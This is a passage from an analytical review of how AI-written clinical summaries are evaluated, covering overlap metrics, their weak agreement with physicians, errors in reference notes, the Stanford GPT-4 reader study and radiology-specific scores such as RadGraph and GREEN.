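Correct paraphrases lose the most points. Other studies have measured this loss on real texts, though on answers to medical questions rather than summaries. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reworded correct answers and scored them against the originals with a word-overlap measure. The reworded answers averaged 0.47. Adding medical synonyms and reducing words to their basic forms raised the average only to 0.53, which the study treats as the highest score an AI-generated answer could be expected to reach. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*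 describes a similar problem with ROUGE in a test of clinical advice. The clinicians' reference texts were terse and full of local abbreviations, so equivalent answers from the models shared few words with them. The researchers switched to ratings by three clinicians.

This also makes the effect of in-context examples harder to interpret. Van Veen and colleagues prompted the model to "use the examples to guide word choice". Examples from the same dataset show a model which facts to select and which house style to follow, and both raise its scores. A rise in BLEU after adding examples is therefore only partly evidence of better summaries.

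The ranking of models can depend on the metric. The sequence-to-sequence models FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 did well on BLEU but less well on the other scores. Van Veen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these models match word choice better than meaning.

### Agreement with physicians

Van Veen and colleagues also had ten physicians compare model summaries with expert summaries, and checked whether the metrics correlated with the physicians' preferences. The Spearman correlations were about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, so the ranking by metric accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the ranking by physicians.

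BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated most with the ratings of completeness, and BERTScore and MEDCON most with correctness. BLEU correlated least with conciseness, which Van Veen and colleagues find plausible because a longer text has more words that can match and avoids the brevity penalty. Where human evaluation is not feasible, they suggest using BLEU and ROUGE-L as a guide to completeness, and BERTScore and MEDCON as a guide to correctness. But the correlations are so low that any of the four would be a poor guide to a single summary.

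The correlations also show only how closely a metric's scores relate to the size of the physicians' preferences, not whether high-scoring summaries are good. A metric measures how similar two summaries are, while the physicians judged which of the two was better, so the researchers ignored the direction of the preference. A model summary that was much better than the expert's and one that was much worse would both be expected to have a low score. Even a perfect correlation would only have shown that physicians see little difference between similar texts.

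The weak correlation may come partly from the ratings. One of the five physicians who compared summaries of patients' questions rated the two summaries in every pair equally correct, so that physician's correctness ratings could not correlate with any score.

In a smaller study from Moscow, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the metrics agree with experts' ratings of summary quality. Six open models each summarised 30 patient records of 1,450 to 4,216 words. The models had to extract what a radiologist needs to interpret an abdominal CT scan. Physicians wrote the reference summaries, and experts rated the 180 model summaries on criteria such as relevance, completeness and hallucinations. The metrics again correlated weakly with the ratings. BERTScore did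 best, which the researchers attribute to its tolerance of synonyms and rephrasing. They also concluded that the metrics were unreliable for detecting factual errors.

*From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-written visit notes, also reports that automatic metrics often fail to match physicians' preferences. *ReEvalMed* (2025) makes the same criticism of BLEU and ROUGE-L for radiology reports, which have specialised scores of their own.

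*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* found better agreement between metrics and physicians' ratings. Nine physicians rated 150 discharge notes written by several open models. A version of Mixtral 8×7B fine-tuned (trained further) on such notes came first in their ratings and on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Two things probably explain the difference from the Stanford result. First, the study compared averages for whole systems, which smooth out the noise that affects correlations over individual summaries. Second, the model's lead in the physicians' ratings was largest for style and structure, which training on the hospital's own notes should improve, and a closer match in style also raises overlap. The result therefore supports using overlap metrics to choose between clearly different systems, but it provides little evidence on whether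 they can detect a wrong side or a missing diagnosis.

### Tests with planted changes

Another way to test a metric is to change a text on purpose and see whether the score changes. Dahlberg, Käenniemi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, after a systematic review. They searched two databases in April 2025 and found 37 peer-reviewed studies that generated clinical notes with language models and evaluated their quality. Most reported ROUGE and BLEU, while fewer used BERTScore or similar measures of meaning. Many also used human raters, but their criteria and methods varied widely.

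Dahlberg and colleagues altered synthetic cases in specific ways and scored the results. Scores based on shared words, such as ROUGE and BLEU, fell when the researchers deleted or modified content, but also when they paraphrased it without changing its meaning. Metrics that compare meaning and language models acting as evaluators tolerated paraphrase better and were still sensitive to relevant changes. How well these methods worked varied with the model and the language.

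The first finding is consistent with the table above, where a wrong side lowers the score by only 0.17. In an experiment, researchers know the score before the change, so they can see any fall. A new model-written summary has no such baseline. A ROUGE-L of 0.83 could mean one wrong word with serious consequences or one harmless synonym, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

This experiment tested the scores against planted changes rather than clinicians' opinions, so it shows which scores react when a note gets worse, but not whether they fall furthest for the errors that doctors consider most serious. The correlations from Stanford and Moscow are more direct evidence of agreement with clinicians. Dahlberg and colleagues recommend combining metrics of meaning, a language model as evaluator and human review of selected cases. They consider overlap in wording useful only for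 cursory checks.

*EvalSense* (2026) describes software that runs this kind of test on a user's own data. It degrades chosen aspects of the texts step by step and checks how closely each evaluation method's scores track the damage. Its developers demonstrated it on ACI-Bench. Testing on its own data is useful for a hospital because a metric that works on one kind of document may fail on another.

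### Errors in the reference summaries

All these metrics assume that the reference is correct. In the Stanford study, some radiologists had confused left and right in their own impressions, and the model had not. If the reference in the example above wrongly said "right", a summary with the correct side would score 0.83 and one that repeated the mistake would score 1.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 reference notes from two public collections of consultations. Of these, 45 came from ACI-Bench and 53 from PriMock57, a set of 57 recorded consultations in which British clinicians saw actors playing patients.

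For each consultation, a language model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript without seeing the clinician's note. Three more model calls checked this list for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing ones, and for information that could not have come from the transcript. A model then compared the note with the transcript and the list, with instructions to accept valid paraphrases. A discrepancy counted as material if it could change how someone understands or manages the patient.

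All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Fact wrong in the note | 139 | 57 |
| Content that the transcript does not support | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertain statement made definite | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |

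The last kind is a certainty error. In one case a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The audit has serious limits. Models carried it out, and no clinician from outside the team checked their findings on these notes. Models also judge importance poorly without guidance. When two models graded the severity of the same 171 possible mistakes, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Written criteria raised the kappa between two graders to 0.66 on a larger set, but also made the grades harsher.

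The standard was strict as well. On 27 consultations for which people had already written fact lists, the extraction recovered 646 of their 650 facts, but its lists were much longer, averaging 42 required facts compared with 24. Fox and colleagues shortened the lists to core facts before building their own test, but in most groups they were still longer than the human lists. They also had a model correct all 98 notes, and 17 of the corrected versions still failed the strictest check, which makes the finding that every original note fails the audit less surprising.

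Some of the 495 missing facts may also be defensible omissions, since a note that records everything the patient mentioned is hard to use and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design. Excluding all 495 still leaves 256 material discrepancies in PriMock57 (4.8 per note) and 135 in ACI-Bench (3.0 per note). These are wrong, unsupported or overconfident statements, which the need to keep a note short doesn't justify. Some of the unsupported statements could be legitimate if the doctor saw something without saying it aloud.

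Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools and benefits from doubts about the standard method, but they have published the evidence for each discrepancy, so others can check the claim. Researchers with a different commercial interest also found faults in clinicians' notes. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found hallucinations in 20% of the reference notes that physicians had written and in 31% of the notes from an AI scribe, a product that records a consultation and drafts the note. All five authors list Suki AI, a scribe vendor, as an affiliation.

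Neither study covers the references for radiology reports, patients' questions or progress notes. The ACI-Bench figure also applies to complete visit notes, while Van Veen and colleagues used only the assessment and plan. Whatever the exact error rates, an omission in a reference can lower the score of a correct summary. Suppose the findings of the example X-ray also mention a new nodule, which the reference leaves out. A summary that matches the reference and adds "New 9 mm nodule." has ten words, six of them in the reference, and scores 12/16 = 0.75. The summary with the wrong side scores higher, at 0.83, although the added finding is correct and may matter most to the patient.

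### What length does to a score

The table below gives the scores of GPT-4, the best model in the Stanford study, with as many in-context examples as its prompt allowed. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Tokens in reference | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i | 14 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 94.7 | 64.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 22 | 29.6 | 53.8 | 91.5 | 55.6 |
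| MIMIC-III | 61 | 11.5 | 34.5 | 89.0 | 36.5 |
| MeQSum | 14 | 10.7 | 37.3 | 92.5 | 59.8 |
| ProbSum | 23 | 3.4 | 27.2 | 86.1 | 31.5 |
| ACI-Bench | 211 | 26.9 | 42.9 | 90.2 | 59.9 |

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 summarised chest X-rays more than twice as well as progress notes. The numbers cannot show this, partly because one mistake costs a different amount on each dataset. Suppose that a summary copies a reference of n words exactly but leaves out an item of k words. Its ROUGE-L score is then:

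ROUGE-L = 2(n − k) / (2n − k)

Suppose a summary matches its reference except that it omits a four-word item, such as a drug allergy. If each word counts as one token, the score falls from 1 to 0.83 with a 14-word reference, but only to 0.99 with a 211-word reference. The loss is about 17 times as large with the short reference, although the danger to the patient is the same.

On ACI-Bench, a one-point fall in the average score could therefore mean that every note lacks a fact of this size, while on Open-i it could mean that one impression in 17 does. Someone comparing two AI scribes by ROUGE-L could easily dismiss a one-point difference that reflects a missing allergy in every note.

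Long notes also contain text that can match the reference without any clinical judgement. In the one ACI-Bench example that Van Veen and colleagues print in full, GPT-4 and the expert open with the same two sentences on the patient's age, medical history and complaint. They also use the same headings for each problem, such as "Medical Reasoning" and "Additional Testing". These matches raise the ACI-Bench score whether or not the treatment plan is right.

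When the reference is very short, a single synonym can change the score a lot. If a radiologist writes "No acute disease" and the model writes "No acute abnormality", ROUGE-L is only 0.67.

The compression ratio also affects the score. Most good summaries of a chest X-ray mention the same one or two findings, but two good doctors could choose different problems from a long progress note. *An Investigation of Evaluation Methods in Automatic Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) points out that a conversation between doctor and patient has many possible correct summaries. If only one of them is used as the reference, a highly compressed summary may score low because it includes different but reasonable content.

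If the reference problem list is "Pneumonia; acute kidney injury", a list with the same two problems in reverse order has a ROUGE-L of 0.75. The order carries some information, since Van Veen and colleagues asked for problems ranked by importance, but the penalties for reordering and omission both depend on the number of words in each name. Leaving out "pneumonia" gives 0.86, while leaving out "acute kidney injury" gives 0.40, only because its name is longer. MEDCON ignores order and normally counts each disorder once, however long its name is.

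A model's score is easier to interpret if researchers also have a second clinician summarise the same source texts, then score those summaries against the same references. If two radiologists' impressions of the same X-rays score only 0.5 against each other, a model that scores 0.5 may be writing impressions as good as theirs.

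## The Stanford comparison of model summaries with expert summaries

Overlap metrics can't show whether a model's summary is better than an expert's. Van Veen and colleagues asked ten physicians to compare the two. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2024 as "Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization".

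### How GPT-4 became the finalist

The researchers began with eight models from 2023 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and six open models that anyone could download (FLAN-T5, FLAN-UL2, Alpaca, Med-Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama-2). Med-Alpaca is a version of Alpaca with extra training on medical questions and answers, but it wrote worse summaries than plain Alpaca, so the extra training didn't carry over to summarising. The researchers dropped both, since Alpaca was already considered weaker than Vicuna and Llama-2.

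The researchers adapted the remaining models in two ways. The first was to add in-context examples to the prompt. For each test text, a program found the most similar texts in the training data and added them with their expert summaries. The second was QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. QLoRA typically needs hundreds or thousands of samples, and the researchers could not use it on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because OpenAI does not publish their weights. Fine-tuning usually beat a single in-context example for the better open models. With enough in-context examples, most models outperformed FLAN-T5, the best fine-tuned model.

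GPT-4, given as many examples as fitted into its prompt, generally scored highest and was the only model included in the reader study. The researchers picked it using overlap metrics, which correlate only weakly with physicians' judgements, so the physicians might have preferred another model's summaries.

### What the physicians compared

Five radiologists judged summaries of radiology reports, and five hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on hospital wards, judged summaries of patients' questions and of progress notes. For each task, all five readers saw the same 100 randomly chosen source texts. Each text appeared with two unlabelled summaries in random order, one from GPT-4 and one from a medical expert. The researchers standardised capital letters, punctuation and line breaks so that the formatting would not reveal which summary came from the model.

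Readers answered three questions about each pair:

- Completeness: which summary captures more of the important information?
- Correctness: which summary includes less false information?
- Conciseness: which summary contains less unimportant information?

The readers chose from five answers, ranging from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. The study collected 4,500 answers. The model's summary was preferred in 36% of them, the two were equivalent in 45%, and the expert's was preferred in 19%. These percentages count answers rather than summaries, so the same summary could be preferred for completeness but not for conciseness.

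The researchers also turned the answers into scores from −10 (the expert's summary is much better) to 10 (the model's is much better). An asterisk marks a statistically significant advantage for the model.

| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8* | 1.7* | 0.0 |
| Patients' questions | 1.6* | 0.6* | 0.6* |
| Progress notes | 2.6* | 0.4 | 0.6* |
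| All three | 2.3* | 0.8* | 0.4* |

If the five answers are equally spaced, a slight preference is worth 5 points. An average of 2.3 is then roughly what the model would score if it were slightly preferred in half of the pairs and tied in the rest. Its advantage in correctness is a third as large, and on progress notes it could be due to chance.

The gain in completeness did not come from longer summaries. For radiology reports, the model's summaries averaged 47 tokens and the experts' 44, and the lengths were just as close for the other two tasks.

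Readers often disagreed about the same pairs. On the completeness of radiology summaries, one radiologist's average score was 4.7 and another's 0.8. The study reports agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that readers agree perfectly and 0 that they agree no more than chance would produce. The values range from 0.21 for the conciseness of patients' questions to 0.77 for the completeness of progress notes. They describe the reliability of the average of five readers, though. A standard formula gives the reliability of a single reader:

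r₁ = r₅ / (5 − 4r₅)

Here r₅ is the value for five readers and r₁ the value for one. r₁ ranges from 0.05 to 0.40, so one physician's judgment of one pair is weak evidence.

### Invented content in both kinds of summary

Van Veen and colleagues also counted three types of fabricated information.

| Type | Model summaries | Expert summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of an ambiguous passage | 6% | 9% |
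| Fact from the source text altered so that it is wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Hallucination (newly invented information) | 5% | 12% |

Unlike the readers' scores, these are absolute rates. They are the study's best evidence that the experts' summaries were fallible too.

The figure of 12% may be too high, because a radiologist writes the impression after looking at the images, and often at earlier images of the same patient. If the impression mentions something true that the findings section leaves out, a checker who sees only the findings will call it a hallucination. Van Veen and colleagues told the readers to disregard phrases in the experts' impressions that compared a scan with an older one or recommended another test, but they do not say whether the count of hallucinations also left these phrases out. The same problem arises wherever the writer of a summary may have known more than its judges.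 *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, a 2023 study of research summaries, put the proportion of fabricated errors in human-written texts at 28%, higher than in the models' texts, but its researchers urged caution about that figure.

### The harm analysis

The 2024 version added an analysis of possible harm to patients. It covered 27 pairs of radiology summaries and 44 pairs of problem lists in which one summary was more complete or more correct than the other. The stated rule was to include a pair if at least one physician strongly preferred one of the summaries or at least two slightly preferred it. For each pair, the researchers asked how severe the harm could be (none, mild or moderate, severe or death) and how likely it was (low, medium or high) if a clinic used the worse summary instead of the better one.

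The experts' summaries scored higher than the model's for both likelihood of harm (14% versus 12%) and extent of harm (22% versus 16%). These percentages cover all samples, including the pairs that readers had rated alike, which the researchers assumed to be harmless.

The published numbers are not fully consistent. One hospitalist's completeness scores for the progress notes averaged 3.4, with a standard deviation of 7.5. On a scale with steps of 5 points, that spread requires a strong preference in at least 55 of the 100 pairs. All of those should have qualified for the harm analysis, but it included 44. The two figures for extent of harm also add up to 38%, while 71 pairs are only 35.5% of the 200 pairs in the two tasks. The harm analysis may have used a smaller batch than the reader study, or counted some pairs on both sides. In any case, the difference in likelihood is small, since two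 percentage points of 200 pairs is four pairs.

### Errors that a comparison cannot show

Suppose an X-ray report mentions a new lung nodule, and both the expert's impression and the model's leave it out. A reader asked which summary captures more of the important information will answer "neither", so the pair counts among the 45% rated equivalent. The harm analysis then excludes the pair and records no harm, although a doctor who relied on either summary could miss a cancer.

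The harm analysis also could not detect a danger common to both summaries in the pairs it did include, because it measured how much worse things would be with the worse summary than with the better one.

"Equivalent" therefore means as good as the expert's summary, however good or bad that summary was. The absolute counts of fabricated information partly make up for this limitation, but the study has no such count for omissions. Van Veen and colleagues also call the equivalent summaries "non-inferior". In clinical trials, that term normally requires researchers to decide beforehand how much worse a new treatment may be, and the study gives no such margin.

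### Testing the title's claim

The reader study covered three of the four tasks. The researchers left out conversations between doctors and patients because reading so many long transcripts would have been impractical. This removed the longest source texts and the longest summaries, so the claim about experts is unsupported for that task.

The study took its expert summaries from existing datasets instead of asking experts to write the best summaries they could. Attending physicians had written the radiology impressions during routine work, for colleagues who could look up anything left out. Three medical experts had written the short versions of patients' questions specifically for that dataset. The model's advantage in completeness was smallest on the patients' questions, at 1.6, compared with 2.8 for radiology. Other differences between the tasks could explain this, but it is consistent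 with the model gaining most against summaries that busy doctors had written for another purpose.

The model's prompt also contained similar cases with expert summaries, and its instructions set limits such as "one question of 15 words or less", or three to seven problems of a few words each. The researchers chose these limits to make the model's summaries about as long as the human ones, which makes the comparison cleaner. The result therefore applies to a model that has many good examples and a suitable length limit. For radiology, the instruction asked only for "minimal text", and this was the one task in which the model did not beat the experts on conciseness.

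Most of the texts came from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, which supplied all the progress notes. The experts' impressions in the reader study averaged 44 tokens, at least twice the average in either chest X-ray collection, so many of the radiology reports must have been CT or MRI reports from MIMIC-III, which come from the same hospital. Van Veen and colleagues call any extrapolation tentative and note that intensive-care notes elsewhere may have a different structure.

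All ten readers are co-authors of the study, and one also gave feedback on its design. Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4, donated computing credits, but the researchers state that no funder took part in the design or analysis. Blinding reduces the risk of bias as long as readers can't recognise the model's style. In at least one case a reader did not, and blamed the model for a hallucination that the expert had written.

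### How the wording changed

The 2023 preprint by Van Veen and colleagues made stronger claims than the 2024 journal article. They wrote of "overwhelming evidence" from the reader study and reported that, in 500 comparisons of radiology summaries, no reader found the expert's more correct. The journal article contains neither statement, and its scores contradict the second. One radiologist's correctness scores averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 3.2, which is impossible unless some scores favoured the expert.

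Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, simplified the claim further in a 2024 news item by dropping the word "adapted" from the headline, *AI can Outperform Humans in Writing Medical Summaries*. In the text, it understated the result by reporting that physicians had found the AI summaries "at least as good" almost half the time (45%). That is the share rated equal, and 81% were rated equal or better.

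### The scoping review's criticism

Bednarczyk and colleagues open their review with the Stanford claim and write that a careful look at the study's design and evaluation calls it into question. They don't list their objections to this study, but several of their general criticisms apply to it. The study relied on old records, and nobody used the summaries in real care. It tested the chosen model on the same collections that supplied the model's examples, so it can't show how the model would do at another hospital. They also cite a proposal that human evaluations should cover at least 130 documents. The Stanford readers saw 300 source texts in all, but only 100 for each task.

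The Stanford study was unusually thorough for its time. Among the 30 studies in the review, it was the only one that analysed risks to patients and one of only four that reported how far raters agreed. Only six reported blinding their raters, and of the 18 that gave the size of their human evaluation, ten used 50 documents or fewer. Although its title includes the qualifier "can", the evidence supports a narrower claim, that GPT-4, given expert examples and a length limit, wrote short summaries of single documents that physicians rated, on average, slightly better than the existing ones.

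### Later reader studies

Most of the newer comparisons cover one kind of document each. None of those below combines radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes as the Stanford study did, or uses a model from 2026.

The result closest to Stanford's comes from emergency medicine, where doctors open a patient's note with a "one-liner", a sentence on the patient's history and complaint. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one-liners from the notes of earlier hospital stays, with three similar examples in each prompt. Emergency physicians compared these with the treating doctors' own, without knowing who had written which. Across 99 visits, they preferred the model's sentence in 50.5% and the doctor's in 38.4%, and had no preference in 11.1%. Excluding ties, they preferred the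 model's 56.8% of the time, but the confidence interval (46.4% to 66.7%) includes an even split. Their ratings from 1 to 5 favoured the model more clearly, with 4.18 against 3.40 for accuracy and 3.69 against 3.25 for completeness.

The treating doctors had talked to their patients and examined them, while the reviewers had only the notes available to the model. A true detail that a doctor learned at the bedside could therefore look invented, as could a detail that a radiologist knew from the images in the Stanford study. For this reason, Golchini and colleagues consider their effects likely upper bounds. Only one reviewer judged each case, so they could not measure agreement between reviewers. They also cite Stanford's 81% as if it covered conversations, which the Stanford readers did not judge.

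Results were less favourable for longer documents. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, applied the three Stanford criteria to 292 pairs of Dutch discharge summaries from 16 departments of one hospital. Each summary described a whole hospital stay. GPT-4o wrote the AI-generated versions inside the hospital's record system. Eight clinicians, two to each pair, scored every summary separately from 1 to 5.

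| Median score | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (out of 15) | 14 | 14 |

Here the physicians' summaries scored higher on completeness, probably in part because they were longer. They averaged 204 words and the model's 124, whereas the Stanford summaries were about equally long. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine use, but only 85.3% of the model's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%) and none of the physicians'. The raters may have mistrusted some of the model's summaries because of their style, since clinicians in the group's earlier work could usually tell which summaries a model had written. Mehri and colleagues report that the raters found no hallucinations, but the raters did not have the full patient records, so they could have caught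 only implausible ones.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a San Francisco study, compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays of three to six days and found no significant difference in overall quality. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the model's summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. Practical Reviews, a digest of medical research, adds that they contained more errors. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared physicians' and model-generated versions of the notes that tell the next team what it needs to know about a patient. Physicians' notes scored higher on every quality rated, including completeness (4.16 against 4.00), correctness (4.90 against 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

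The clearest Stanford result, the advantage in completeness, reappeared for one-sentence summaries but not for discharge summaries or handoff notes. These studies also used different models, prompts and length limits, so the type of document may not be the only reason for the difference.

Stanford has since started using a tool that drafts discharge summaries. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that doctors on one unit could use it from August 2025. The doctors reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the drafts as low risk.

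In a trial in Kyoto, the doctors and the model had the same information. For *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) wrote records for six fictional eye patients and asked 17 physicians to write a discharge summary and a referral letter for each. Eight of the physicians edited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and nine wrote the documents themselves. Five ophthalmologists then rated the results without knowing who had written them. The edited drafts did better in most categories than the documents physicians wrote alone, and the unedited drafts were rated lowest of the three. Takayama and colleagues chose a small model for its speed, and a larger one might have done better. But their own department helped develop the tool, so they had no obvious reason to make its unedited drafts look bad.

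## Radiology reports

Radiology archives suit research on summaries because radiologists end almost every report with a conclusion, called the impression. The findings serve as the source text and the impression as a ready-made reference summary.

### Where the three collections come from

Open-i began with about 4,000 chest X-ray studies from the Indiana Network for Patient Care. Of these, 3,400 were selected for image quality and diagnostic content, so reports on poor images may be rarer in the dataset than in an ordinary clinic.

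The chest X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR come from Beth Israel Deaconess and date from 2011 to 2016. The CT and MRI reports in MIMIC-III come from intensive-care stays at the same hospital between 2001 and 2012. Van Veen and colleagues used versions of both datasets prepared by the organisers of RadSum23, a 2023 competition in summarising radiology reports.

An earlier paper, *RadAdapt* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), lists 79,790 MIMIC-III reports by type of scan. Head CTs make up 39%, CTs of the abdomen and chest another 36%, and MRI scans only 15%. A good score on this collection therefore mostly reflects how well a model summarizes pre-2013 CT reports on very ill patients.

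### What the impression adds to the findings

Radiologists who write an impression have seen the images and know what the referring doctor wants to find out. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (2018) points out that they also consider the patient's condition, and it cites research in which more than half of referring physicians read only the impression. Radiologists therefore have good reason to include anything the reader needs, even if it isn't in the findings.

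Trienes, Youssef and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization*, measured how far impressions depart from the wording of the findings. On average, 73% of the word pairs in a MIMIC-CXR impression and 87% in an Open-i impression do not occur in the findings. Much of this is harmless rewording, as when "the lungs are clear" becomes "no acute cardiopulmonary process". But some passages in the MIMIC-CXR impressions had no basis anywhere in the report. Some reports had identical findings but different impressions, so a model given only the findings cannot match both.

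Comparisons with older scans cause a particular problem. A radiologist who has the earlier image can properly write "unchanged". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out that models trained on such reports without the earlier scans learn to write these comparisons anyway. An invented example shows how a score can reward this. The findings mention a small left pleural effusion, and the radiologist, who has an older X-ray open, writes:

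> Small left pleural effusion, unchanged since March.

A model that sees only the findings should write "Small left pleural effusion." Against a seven-word reference, its ROUGE-L score, which measures shared words in the same order, is 2 × 4 / (4 + 7) = 0.73. Adding a guess of "unchanged" raises the score to 2 × 5 / (5 + 7) = 0.83 if the reference contains that word. If the effusion has grown and the reference has "larger" instead, the score falls to 0.67. Guessing therefore raises the average score when more than 36% of the guesses are right. A developer who uses this score to choose prompts or train a model will favour invented comparisons. Recommendations such as "CT advised" have a similar effect, because a model loses points for omitting advice in the reference that the findings do not contain.

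Trienes and colleagues also asked domain experts to compare the output of four summarising systems with the radiologists' impressions. Omissions reached 52% and additions 57% for the worst systems. These figures measure differences from those impressions, so an "addition" may be a true finding. The researchers suspect that some of the radiologists' choices depended on factors that the reports don't record.

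Models can diagnose much more accurately when they have information from outside the findings. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten open models derive diagnoses from 4,293 brain MRI reports from three Chinese hospitals. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got every diagnosis right for 72.0% of patients when it had only the findings as the radiologist had written them. It reached 87.1% when the findings were in a fixed structure and the patient's clinical information was added.

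A hospital's house style also affects scores. The model in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* scored 51.0 on ROUGE-L for MRI reports from one San Francisco hospital and 24.6 for those from another hospital in the same institution. The scores alone cannot show whether the model wrote worse impressions at the second hospital or only used different words from the radiologists there.

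### Scores made for radiology

RadGraph is a collection of radiology reports in which annotators marked the medical terms and the relations between them. A program trained on it labels each term in a new report as anatomy or as an observation, and each observation as present, absent or uncertain. The F1-RadGraph score then compares the labelled terms of a summary with those of the reference:

F1 = 2 × shared terms / (terms in the summary + terms in the reference)

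Some versions also compare the relations, for example which effusion is on which side.

GREEN, from 2024, gives both texts to a language model, which counts the findings that match and the errors that are clinically significant. It uses six kinds of error:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison that the reference does not contain
- a missing change since an earlier scan

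The score is the share of matches:

GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors)

The next table applies both scores to some of the invented summaries from the section on overlap metrics. The reference is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The values assume that the program and the model make no mistakes of their own, and that the model classifies every error as significant.

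| Summary | ROUGE-L | F1-RadGraph | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 or 1 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax. | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| No pneumothorax. | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Little fluid around the left lung, no collapsed lung. | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1 |

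Unlike MEDCON, F1-RadGraph penalises a lost "no" or an added "possible", but it gives the correct lay version the lowest score. GREEN can score the lay version as correct. It may or may not penalise an added "possible", because none of its six categories covers certainty errors and the result depends on whether the model assigns the error to one of them anyway.

When scores are averaged, F1-RadGraph may add little to ROUGE-L. *RadAdapt* reports both for eight combinations of model and training method. F1-RadGraph is 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than ROUGE-L in every case, and the two scores rank the combinations almost identically.

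Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, checked GREEN against experts on two collections. RadEval has 148 chest X-ray studies with experts' error counts, and RaTE-Eval has 444 test pairs from many kinds of scan, with an expert score from 0 to 5 for each. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

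Here τ measures how far the score and the expert agree on which of any two reports is better. Across three models, GREEN reached a τ of 0.29 to 0.33 on RadEval and 0.34 to 0.43 on RaTE-Eval. With the best of ten models, it reached 0.45 on RaTE-Eval, so GREEN and the experts put about 72% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bologna and colleagues' own method, VERT, has the model give an overall score directly and did slightly better, with a τ of at most 0.46.

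An open model fine-tuned on RaTE-Eval reached 0.58 on that dataset but only 0.19 on RadEval. A hospital therefore can't assume that a score that works on one set of reports will work on its own reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with more reasoning, falling from 0.45 at low effort to 0.20 at high effort.

For comparison, radiologists who counted errors in the same altered reports for *RadMatch* (2026) agreed with each other at a τ of about 0.70. GREEN was tested on different reports, so the comparison is only approximate. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations insignificant. GREEN counts only significant errors, so its result depends heavily on which errors are judged significant.

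Bologna and colleagues also inserted one to three errors into correct reports. The language models found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever there was more than one. A score of this type may therefore be too high for a summary that leaves out several findings. The problem with the reference also affects this score, so in the effusion example, GREEN could count the honest summary as omitting a change since the earlier scan.

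### Left–right errors

In one pair of impressions, the expert had confused left and right and GPT-4 had not, and the Stanford study's five radiologists rated GPT-4's version higher. Reports from other hospitals contain similar errors. In RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model searched 55,339 chest X-ray reports from a New York hospital for errors. Both models flagged the same error in 606 reports, and two radiologists checked 200 of these, 50 for each type of error.

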